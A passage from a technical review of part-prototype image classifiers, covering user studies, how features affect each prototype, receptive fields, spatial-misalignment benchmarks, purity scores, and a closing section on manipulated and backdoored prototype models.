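Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. They believed right predictions more often than wrong ones by 19.6 points with ProtoPNet, the largest gap, and by almost nothing with ProtoTree. In the four-way task, participants did better with the post-hoc heat maps than with either prototype model. But when the ordinary network was wrong, participants with GradCAM picked the right class only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Kim and colleagues don't give this figure for the prototype models.

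Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to its matched patch. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. One reason may be that the scores hardly vary. In an example that Elhadri and colleagues reproduce, they all lie between 0.960 and 0.993.

For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, and neither was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues were looking for a negative correlation, presumably because the best match has rank 1. They conclude that human and model judgments differ, but the result leaves open how far people and ProtoPNet agree. The reported p-values fit a correlation calculated from only ten points, and with so few, even −0.6 would not have been significant.

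*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues asked HIVE's participants for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people give unreliably, and that they hid the similarity scores and grouped the prototypes by class. The objection to ratings is fair, but Kim and colleagues had to hide the scores because participants could otherwise have picked the class with the highest total without looking at the pictures. A stronger objection is that they also had to simplify the explanations. Participants shown ProtoTree made only the last two decisions on a path of up to ten, because the full tree had overwhelmed people in pilot studies.

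Participants valued the explanations even though they often couldn't use them. On average, a black box without explanations had to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

### A user study from 2026

Newer models produce concepts that people can recognise more reliably. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns 1,024 concept vectors on a frozen DINOv2 backbone without class labels. For each picture, the model selects 16 of these vectors and assigns every position to the nearest of the 16, so concepts can't overlap.

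The researchers compared DisParQ with PIP-Net and with CFM, which names its concepts using a text vocabulary. They showed 120 people the patches that best match a concept, next to a new picture with four marked regions. Participants had to choose the region where the model had found the concept, or answer "none of the above". Random guessing would be correct at most 25% of the time.

| Model | All | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet |
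|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | 51.5% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 48.6% |
| PIP-Net | 60.1% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| DisParQ | 69.0% | 65.0% | 72.9% | 69.3% |

DisParQ did better than both other models overall, but its small lead over PIP-Net on birds is not statistically significant. Each figure for a single dataset is based on only seven concepts per model. The significance tests account for differences between participants but not for which concepts they happened to see.

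Participants also rated how consistently each concept showed the same visual feature. On PartImageNet, they rated all three models similarly low, yet they matched DisParQ's concepts to the right region 16 percentage points more often than PIP-Net's. Consistency ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether people can use a concept.

These figures can't be compared directly with HIVE's, because finding the right part of a picture is a different task from finding the right species. In *ProDG* (2026), which presents a post-hoc method for generating pictures of prototypes, people chose which of several explanations fitted a picture. They were less accurate on birds than on ImageNet. Bird species share most of their parts, so a person can recognise a wing without knowing which species it belongs to.

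Even a participant who picks the right region knows only part of how DisParQ classifies the image. The model also stores a code for how each concept looks in the picture, and removing these codes lowered accuracy by 12.2 points. A small transformer then combines the concepts and codes, and its computation is harder to follow than ProtoPNet's weighted sum.

### Colour, shape or texture

Suppose a prototype shows the orange beak and white neck of a pelican, and a patch in a new photograph scores 4 against it. The score could reflect the colour of the beak, its shape or the white feathers, and the squared distance behind the score doesn't show which. Nauta and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to judge similarity by shape, while some networks rely more on texture.

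Nauta and colleagues find out what a prototype responds to by changing one feature of a photograph and measuring how much the score falls. They shift the hues, reduce the saturation or contrast, warp shapes with a wave pattern, or smooth away fine texture. The importance of a feature is the original score minus the new score at the same position. If a score of 4.0 drops to 1.5 when the hues change and to 3.8 when the shapes change, hue has an importance of 2.5 and shape 0.2.

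A feature's overall importance to a prototype is its average importance over all training photographs, weighted by each photograph's score. If hue has an importance of 2.5 in a photograph that scores 4.0 and 0.1 in one that scores 0.5, the plain average is 1.3, but the weighted average is (4.0 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) / 4.5 = 2.2. The weighting prevents photographs that don't contain the prototype's part from making every feature look unimportant.

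In a ProtoPNet trained on birds, one prototype shows webbed feet but responds mainly to hue and hardly at all to shape. The photographs of other species that match it best show red feet, not webbed ones. Another prototype seems to show a red eye, but it also matches black-eyed birds, because it responds to light and dark stripes around the eye. Several white pelican prototypes look almost the same to a person, although one depends mainly on shape and contrast, another on texture and two on hue.

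The method's results can't be checked against a ground truth, because nobody knows independently what a prototype stands for. Nauta and colleagues also did not test whether the method helps people. Smoothing the texture may also blur shapes a little. To make the features comparable, the researchers adjusted the strength of each change until all the changes moved the latent vectors by the same average amount, so the importance values depend on that choice.

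Nauta and colleagues also say that importance values computed from training photographs agree with those from test photographs, and they cite extremely small p-values as confirmation. In the test they used, a small p-value normally indicates a difference, so the published p-values don't support that claim. The matching photographs with red feet and striped eyes are better evidence that the method works.

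### More patches for each concept

A person can also narrow down a concept's meaning by looking at several examples. If all the patches are the same blue but differ in shape, the concept is probably the colour. *This Looks Like Those* makes this possible with ball-shaped prototypes, which give every patch vector inside the ball the same maximum similarity score.

If the balls are too small, many contain no training patches. With a ResNet-50 backbone and a starting radius of 4.0, only about 61 balls contained any. Removing the empty ones and retraining the last layer lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%. With a starting radius of 4.5, 188 balls contained patches and accuracy stayed at 85.2%. Balls that are too large mix patches with different meanings, which makes them ambiguous again.

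For one ruby-throated hummingbird, an ordinary ProtoPNet shows a single patch with a red throat, which implies that the red throat is the evidence. The version with several patches shows both red and grey throats, always below a grey head and above a white breast, so the throat's colour may matter less than the single patch suggests.

In a user study with ten test pictures, participants saw explanations for a model's two highest-scoring classes and chose which one it had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with several patches per prototype and 51.5% with ProtoPNet's single patches, which is no better than guessing. The improvement is statistically significant but modest, since people who knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 62%.

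Showing more patches also reveals prototypes with no single meaning. In the user study for *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), people marked prototypes that seemed inconsistent and sorted each one's patches into two concepts. The program then split each marked prototype to match, and the same people judged whether the two new prototypes were more consistent than the old one.

### Separate scores for colour and shape

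*LucidPPN* (2024) splits the network into two branches. One handles colour, and the other receives only a greyscale version of the picture, so it has to rely on shape and texture. The model multiplies the two branches' values for each part at each position, keeps the highest product for each part, and averages these products to get the logit.

If the grey branch gives a wing a score of 0.9 and the colour branch gives it 0.2, the product is 0.18, and a person can see that the colour was wrong. Unlike the importance values of Nauta and colleagues, these two scores are part of the classifier's calculation, so they can be read without altering the picture.

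The separation is incomplete because shape and texture share one branch. Elhadri and colleagues write that the model explains matches by colour but overlooks other features, such as shape and texture. A grey picture also preserves brightness, so the grey branch can still distinguish a white wing from a black one. The design may also reduce accuracy somewhat, since LucidPPN scored lower than PIP-Net on birds with the same type of backbone, although the scores come from different training runs.

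### Retraining on human ratings

Researchers can try to remove odd matches through training instead of explaining them. In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2024) had online workers rate 700 pairs of a prototype and a bird photograph from 1 to 5, with six workers rating each pair. They used 500 of the pairs to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two pairs people would rate higher. It was right in 90.1% of comparisons on the remaining pairs.

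Li and colleagues then corrected trained ProtoPNets in three steps:

1. **Reweighing.** Prototypes with low predicted ratings move towards training patches with higher ones.
2. **Reselection.** Randomly chosen patches with acceptable predicted ratings replace the worst prototypes.
3. **Retraining.** The whole network trains again with ProtoPNet's original loss.

The first two steps lowered accuracy on birds from 76–80% to 50–63%, because the backbone and the last layer no longer fitted the prototypes. After retraining, five of the six models were 0.8 to 2.0 points more accurate than before the corrections, and the sixth was 0.3 points less accurate. Some of this gain may come from the extra training. The average predicted rating rose from 0.47 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1.

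However, the raters saw heat maps on photographs and never compared a prototype with a patch. They mainly rated how well the highlighted area covered the bird, and could adjust the rating by one point for how characteristic the body part was. The method therefore moves prototypes off the background, which is useful, but it doesn't train the model's similarity scores to match human judgments of likeness. A head prototype that responds to compression artifacts would get a high rating as long as the heat map covers the head.

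### A 0 that counts against 0

The small digit model of García-Cuesta and colleagues shows that a person can agree with a model about which pictures resemble a prototype without knowing how the model uses that resemblance. The test pictures nearest to its prototype of a clear 0 are all zeros, so a person would conclude that closeness to the prototype counts as evidence for 0.

But the head's weights give this prototype a share of 66% for "other digits" and only 34% for 0. Based on these shares, reducing a picture's squared distance to the prototype by one unit raises the logit for "other digits" by about 0.66 relative to the logit for 0. García-Cuesta and colleagues warn that such a prototype can mislead anyone who sees only the pictures.

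They also propose a score that measures how concentrated each prototype's weight is on one class, from 0 for equal shares to 1 for a single class. The decoy would score about 0.08, because its weight is split almost equally, 66% to 34%. But a picture of a 0 that gave all its weight to "other digits" would score 1, so the score can't detect a prototype that looks like one class but counts towards another. ProtoPNet largely avoids this problem by assigning each prototype to a class in advance and starting with a positive weight for that class. In any model with freely learned weights, a person has to read the weights as well as look at the pictures.

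### The defence that the explanation is faithful

Defenders of prototype models can reply that the explanation is accurate even when a person finds a match odd, because the model did compute the match's score and add it to the logit. A person who sees an odd match then learns something about the model, and may rightly trust it less.

This defence works well when the fault is visible, as with a prototype that shows sky. It fails when a match looks sensible but has a different cause, as with the compressed photographs or the red feet, because the person has no reason to look further. HIVE's participants believed 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, even though the similarity scores behind the explanations had produced those predictions.

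Being faithful to the calculation is also easy. An ordinary linear head computes its logit as a sum of products, and a list of all the products would be perfectly faithful, but few people would call it an explanation. ProtoPNet adds pictures to its sum, but these help only if a person sees in them the similarity the model measured. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that a person who finds two patches similar for a different reason would have to interpret the latent vectors to understand the score, and those vectors come from the opaque backbone.

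Still, their equivalence is too strong in one direction, because patches that look alike to most people need not be close in latent space. A radiologist can tell apart two patches of tissue that look identical to most people, and a good model might do the same. Li and colleagues acknowledge that human ratings may penalise features that confuse people but are useful for prediction. For an explanation to work, patches with high similarity scores must look alike to someone who knows the subject, and for the same reason that they scored highly.

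The user studies provide little evidence about such experts. HIVE's participants were online workers, and Kim and colleagues themselves suggest testing bird experts. Hoffmann and colleagues consider the problem minor for birds, because anyone can see that a stomach is not a head. They are more concerned about medical images, where people might use a model's explanations to learn about a disease and would be less likely to notice a false match.

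## Whether the marked image region is the evidence used

ProtoPNet marks a rectangle on the new photograph and gives a similarity score for it. The score comes from a patch vector, which the backbone may have computed from pixels all over the photograph. The rectangle may therefore mislead people, who will naturally assume that the pixels inside it produced the score.

### Receptive fields

The receptive field of a patch vector is the set of pixels that can affect it. In a convolutional backbone such as VGG or ResNet, each layer typically computes a value from a 3 by 3 square of values in the layer below. A value depends on 3 by 3 pixels after one such layer, 5 by 5 after two, and 7 by 7 after three. The receptive field grows faster in later layers because the backbone halves its grid several times. After four halvings, neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, and each further layer makes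 the receptive field 32 pixels wider.

In VGG-16, the patch vector at the centre of the 7 by 7 grid depends on a square of 212 by 212 pixels, about 90% of the photograph. A patch vector at a corner depends on about 30% of the photograph, because most of its square falls outside the image. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* reports that a patch vector depends on an average of 52.5% of the photograph in VGG-16 and 70.4% in VGG-19. In most backbones used in prototype models, every patch vector depends on every pixel, yet the highlighted pixels make up only about 5% of the photograph.

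The position of the rectangle is also uncertain. ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 by 7 map of scores to the size of the photograph, which assumes that each patch vector describes the square at the same position in the picture. The training loss doesn't require this. If a layer swapped the rows and columns of the grid, the highest scores and the prediction would stay the same, but the rectangle for a beak in the top right corner would appear at the bottom left. Convolutional layers don't swap positions like this, but they can carry information from one position to the next.

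A receptive field is only an upper limit on the area that affects a patch vector, because distant pixels within it may have almost no effect. Researchers can either shrink the receptive field or measure how much the pixels outside the rectangle matter.

### PixPNet

PixPNet, the model from *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, shrinks the receptive field by using a shallower backbone or cutting one off at an earlier layer. It also draws its heat maps differently, by computing the exact receptive field of each patch vector and filling it with that vector's score. Where receptive fields overlap, each pixel gets the highest of their scores.

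The table gives PixPNet's accuracy on whole photographs from CUB-200-2011, with three backbones cut after their fourth or fifth block of layers. The receptive field is given as the average share of the photograph it covers.

| Backbone | Receptive field, four blocks | Accuracy, four blocks | Receptive field, five blocks | Accuracy, five blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 9.7% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 78.1% |
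| VGG-16 | 15.7% | 76.4% | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19 | 22.8% | 77.1% | 70.4% | 80.1% |

Removing the fifth block lowers accuracy by about three percentage points. Some of that loss may come from having fewer layers rather than from the smaller receptive field. The most accurate PixPNet, with a ResNeXt backbone, reaches 81.8%, but its patch vectors depend on the whole photograph.

The paper describes PixPNet as the only prototype model that truly locates parts. This claim is convincing for the smallest receptive fields, but not for those that cover half the photograph or more. The smallest cover 9.7% of the photograph, a square about 70 pixels wide, which is roughly enough for a bird's head.

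The paper also tests whether the heat maps pick out the right pixels. The test starts with an image of random noise and restores the photograph's pixels one at a time, beginning with those the heat map rates highest, until the prototype's score returns to its original value. With VGG-16 cut after four blocks, this took 7.0% of the pixels when the order came from PixPNet's map and 35.5% when it came from ProtoPNet's enlarged map. With VGG-19 cut at the same place, it took 21.4% and 99.9% respectively. The network was the same in each comparison, so the enlarged map must have given some important pixels too low a rating.

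### Changing the picture outside the rectangle

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much the pixels outside the rectangle matter. For each test photograph, their program finds the prototype with the highest score and draws a rectangle around the top 10% of values in its heat map. It then changes the pixels outside the rectangle in 40 small steps chosen to lower that prototype's score. The pixels inside stay exactly as they were, so the score would not change if it depended only on them. The benchmark reports four numbers:

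- **Activation change** is the percentage by which the prototype's highest score falls. A fall from 4 to 1 is a change of 75%.
- **Location change** is the share of the old and new rectangles' combined area that they don't have in common. If two equal rectangles share half their area, the change is 67%.
- **Rank change** is the number of additional prototypes from wrong classes that now score higher than this one.
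- **Accuracy change** is the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

Sacha and colleagues tested four models on birds with a ResNet-34 backbone and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Model | Activation change | Location change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
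| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |

ProtoPNet's top score falls by almost a quarter and its accuracy by 8.2 points, although the region marked as the strongest match hasn't changed. Large receptive fields seem to be part of the reason. With a VGG-16 backbone, which has smaller receptive fields, the activation change fell to 7.0% and the rank change to 1.2, but accuracy still dropped by 6.1 points.

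Activation changes are hard to compare between models because they depend on the formula for the score. If a squared distance grows from 0.01 to 0.02, ProtoPNet's logarithmic score falls by 15%, but ProtoTree's exponential score falls by 1%. This may be why ProtoTree has a much smaller activation change than ProtoPNet but a similar rank change and a larger loss of accuracy.

The pixel changes are also a worst case, like the invisible noise that moved a head prototype to a bird's stomach. The benchmark includes no ordinary black-box network, so it doesn't show how much accuracy one would lose under similar changes. It shows that pixels outside the rectangle can affect the score, but not how much they affect it in a typical photograph.

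Sacha and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to cover random rectangles of the training pictures with grey or noise. For ProtoPNet on birds, this alone reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.2 points to 1.6 and raised accuracy on unaltered photographs to 78.6%. The second is to run each training picture through the network again with everything outside the marked region blanked out, and add a loss term that penalises any change in the prototype's map. This makes training about 40% longer. With both remedies at the strongest setting, the activation change fell to 1.7% and the location change to 8.5%.

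On cars, covering random rectangles made no difference by itself, and accuracy still fell from 88.1% to 77.8%. With both remedies, accuracy fell only from 88.0% to 86.4%. On birds, ProtoPool's results barely improved with either remedy.

### ProtoQuant's results

In 2026, Janusz and colleagues ran the benchmark on ProtoQuant, the model that learns a codebook for a frozen backbone. They list the four older models for comparison, but their row for ProtoTree mistakenly repeats ProtoPNet's numbers for everything except the location change, including the fall in accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2%. ProtoTree's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 70.4%, the largest loss of the four. The mistake doesn't affect ProtoQuant's lead.

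| Model | Backbone | Activation change | Location change | Rank change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 6.80% | 11.72% | 0.34 | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| ProtoQuant | DeiT-Small | 0.07% | 20.30% | 0.23 | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| ProtoViT | Vision transformer | 2.92% | 21.68% | 1.28 | 85.4% | 82.8% |
| InfoDisent | Vision transformer | 0.11% | 0.37% | 13.66 | 83.7% | 67.2% |

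When the image is changed outside the marked rectangle, ProtoQuant loses 1.7 points of accuracy with ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.35 with DeiT-Small, a transformer whose patch vectors can each draw on the whole image. A large receptive field therefore doesn't necessarily make a model sensitive to such changes.

InfoDisent shows why no single measure is enough. Its top prototype keeps the same score and location, but accuracy falls by 16.5 points because other prototypes now score higher. For ProtoQuant with DeiT-Small, the score hardly changes but the marked region moves noticeably. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate methods of drawing the region, which would be a problem for anyone who relies on it.

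Some of ProtoQuant's advantage may come from its backbone and training rather than its codebook. The four older models used ResNet-34, a much weaker backbone. ProtoQuant's training also includes CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image over another, much like the covered rectangles that helped ProtoPNet. If the frozen backbones were trained similarly, they would already have been less sensitive to such changes.

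ProtoQuant's score may also be insensitive by design. If the model multiplies cosines by 0.1 before the softmax, as its printed formula implies, a cosine that falls from 0.9 to 0.4 lowers the score by only about 5%. The benchmark's program would then also have more trouble finding damaging changes, because it relies on how the score responds to small changes. If the model divides by 0.1 instead, this objection doesn't apply.

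### Purity, consistency and stability

Three other common scores compare the marked regions with body parts that people have annotated in CUB-200-2011.

**Purity** is a measure from Nauta and colleagues' paper on PIP-Net. For each prototype, the program takes the ten pictures that match it best and marks a 32-by-32-pixel patch in each. Purity is the share of these patches that contain the centre of the same body part. If seven patches contain the centre of the beak and no other part appears more often, the purity is 0.7.

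*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) defines **consistency** and **stability**. Consistency uses pictures of the prototype's own class and a larger square of 72 by 72 pixels. A prototype is consistent if its square contains the same part in at least 80% of the pictures where that part is visible, and the model's score is the percentage of its prototypes that are consistent. Stability is the percentage of pictures in which the square still contains exactly the same parts after random noise is added, averaged over all prototypes.

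A square of 72 by 72 pixels covers a tenth of the photograph and often contains an eye, the beak and the forehead, so even a vague prototype can count as consistent. The scores also depend on how the program draws the region. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* reports that, with the same VGG-16 network of five blocks and the same prototypes, consistency rose from 44.1 to 69.5 when PixPNet's heat maps replaced the enlarged ones.

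Purity depends heavily on the set-up too. Nauta and colleagues report these values for test pictures:

| Model | Backbone | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 0.36 |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet | 0.43 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.93 |

Changing PIP-Net's backbone raises its purity from 0.65 to 0.93, a gain larger than its lead over ProtoPNet with a ResNet. PIP-Net also uses a finer grid than most models. Nauta and colleagues changed the last layers of the ConvNeXt backbone to return a 26 by 26 grid instead of 7 by 7. Patches can then be about 8 pixels apart instead of 32, which makes it easier to place one over the centre of a part.

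Janusz and colleagues retrained PIP-Net with a 7 by 7 grid and froze all but the last stage of the backbone. Its purity fell from the published 0.93 to 0.34, compared with 0.47 for ProtoQuant. They changed the grid and how much of the backbone was trained together, so it isn't clear which caused the drop. The published figure describes one configuration of PIP-Net and is a poor basis for ranking it against models that use coarser grids.

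Low purity can also be misleading, because a prototype can make sense to a person without belonging to any one body part. Nauta and colleagues give the example of a prototype for anything bright blue.

None of the three scores tests whether the marked pixels produced the similarity score. Similarity can peak at the beak in every photograph even if the patch vector there depends on the entire image. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* splits the head of a trained black box into prototypes and reports consistency 3.8 to 9.4 points higher than earlier part-prototype models on four backbones. Willard and colleagues tuned models for consistency and stability, and accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +1.3 points.

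*Tell me why* (2025) adapts the consistency and stability measures to FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds whose parts have exact annotations. It also proposes printing on each explanation the fraction of the class score that the displayed prototypes account for, so that a person could see how much of the evidence is not shown.

### Background and medical images

Sometimes the rectangle accurately marks the evidence the classifier used, but that evidence is poor, as with the American goldfinch prototypes that mark background. Elhadri and colleagues attribute such prototypes to biases in the datasets. For example, if a species usually appears against water, water helps to predict it, and the training loss has no term that favours the bird over the water.

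A rectangle can also contain too many things to be informative. In an example from Elhadri and colleagues, ProtoPNet estimates house prices from pictures of neighbourhoods, and its patches are so large that a person can't tell which feature affected the estimate.

These faults matter more in medicine, where the user needs to know whether the model based its decision on the lesion. Elhadri and colleagues report that part-prototype models do poorly at capturing the region of interest in medical images. Many of the models' prototypes are irrelevant to the diagnosis, few are pure or unique, and the drawn region may not line up with the image. The skin lesion model that Donnelly and colleagues corrected had prototypes of this kind.

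Other medical results are more favourable. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) tested ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and a ProtoPNet variant for breast scans. They classified about as well as black boxes and detected the regions of interest better. This is consistent with the survey, because a model can locate lesions better than a black box and still miss many of them. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, trained ProtoPNet to classify breast masses and asked a radiologist to judge the prototypes, the places they matched and the explanations as a whole. He concludes that the explanations agree with a radiologist's view. An expert's approval is evidence that the marked regions make medical sense, but it can't show that the network used only those regions.

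### Deliberate manipulation

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested whether someone with full access to a prototype model could make its explanations misleading. They replaced the prototypes of ProtoViT, a bird classifier, with patches from photographs of cars. Accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.7% with the best backbone and by 6.7 points with the smallest. The explanations then cited a bird's resemblance to headlights and car doors as the basis for its species label. High accuracy therefore does not show that a model's prototypes are meaningful.

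A person would probably notice whole cars in an explanation of a bird, but Baniecki and Biecek warn that small patches are harder to recognise. Some matches look plausible, such as a black wing paired with a black car door.

Researchers trained PIP-Net models for skin lesions and bone X-rays to change their prediction whenever a small mark appeared in the image. The prediction changed for most marked images, but the explanation often highlighted ordinary tissue instead of the mark. Inspecting the model's prototypes beforehand would not reveal the problem, because the pictures that illustrate them don't contain the mark.

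Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks offer no better guarantee of correctness than black boxes and can create a false sense of security. They suggest concept bottleneck models where security matters, because people can compare labelled concepts with the image. They also propose having people inspect and correct prototypes, for example with ProtoPDebug, and training prototype models on ImageNet so that researchers can run standard robustness tests on them. These defences remain largely untested. Baniecki and Biecek knew of no work on hidden triggers in concept bottleneck models, and leakage lets these models pass on information that their concept names don't reveal.
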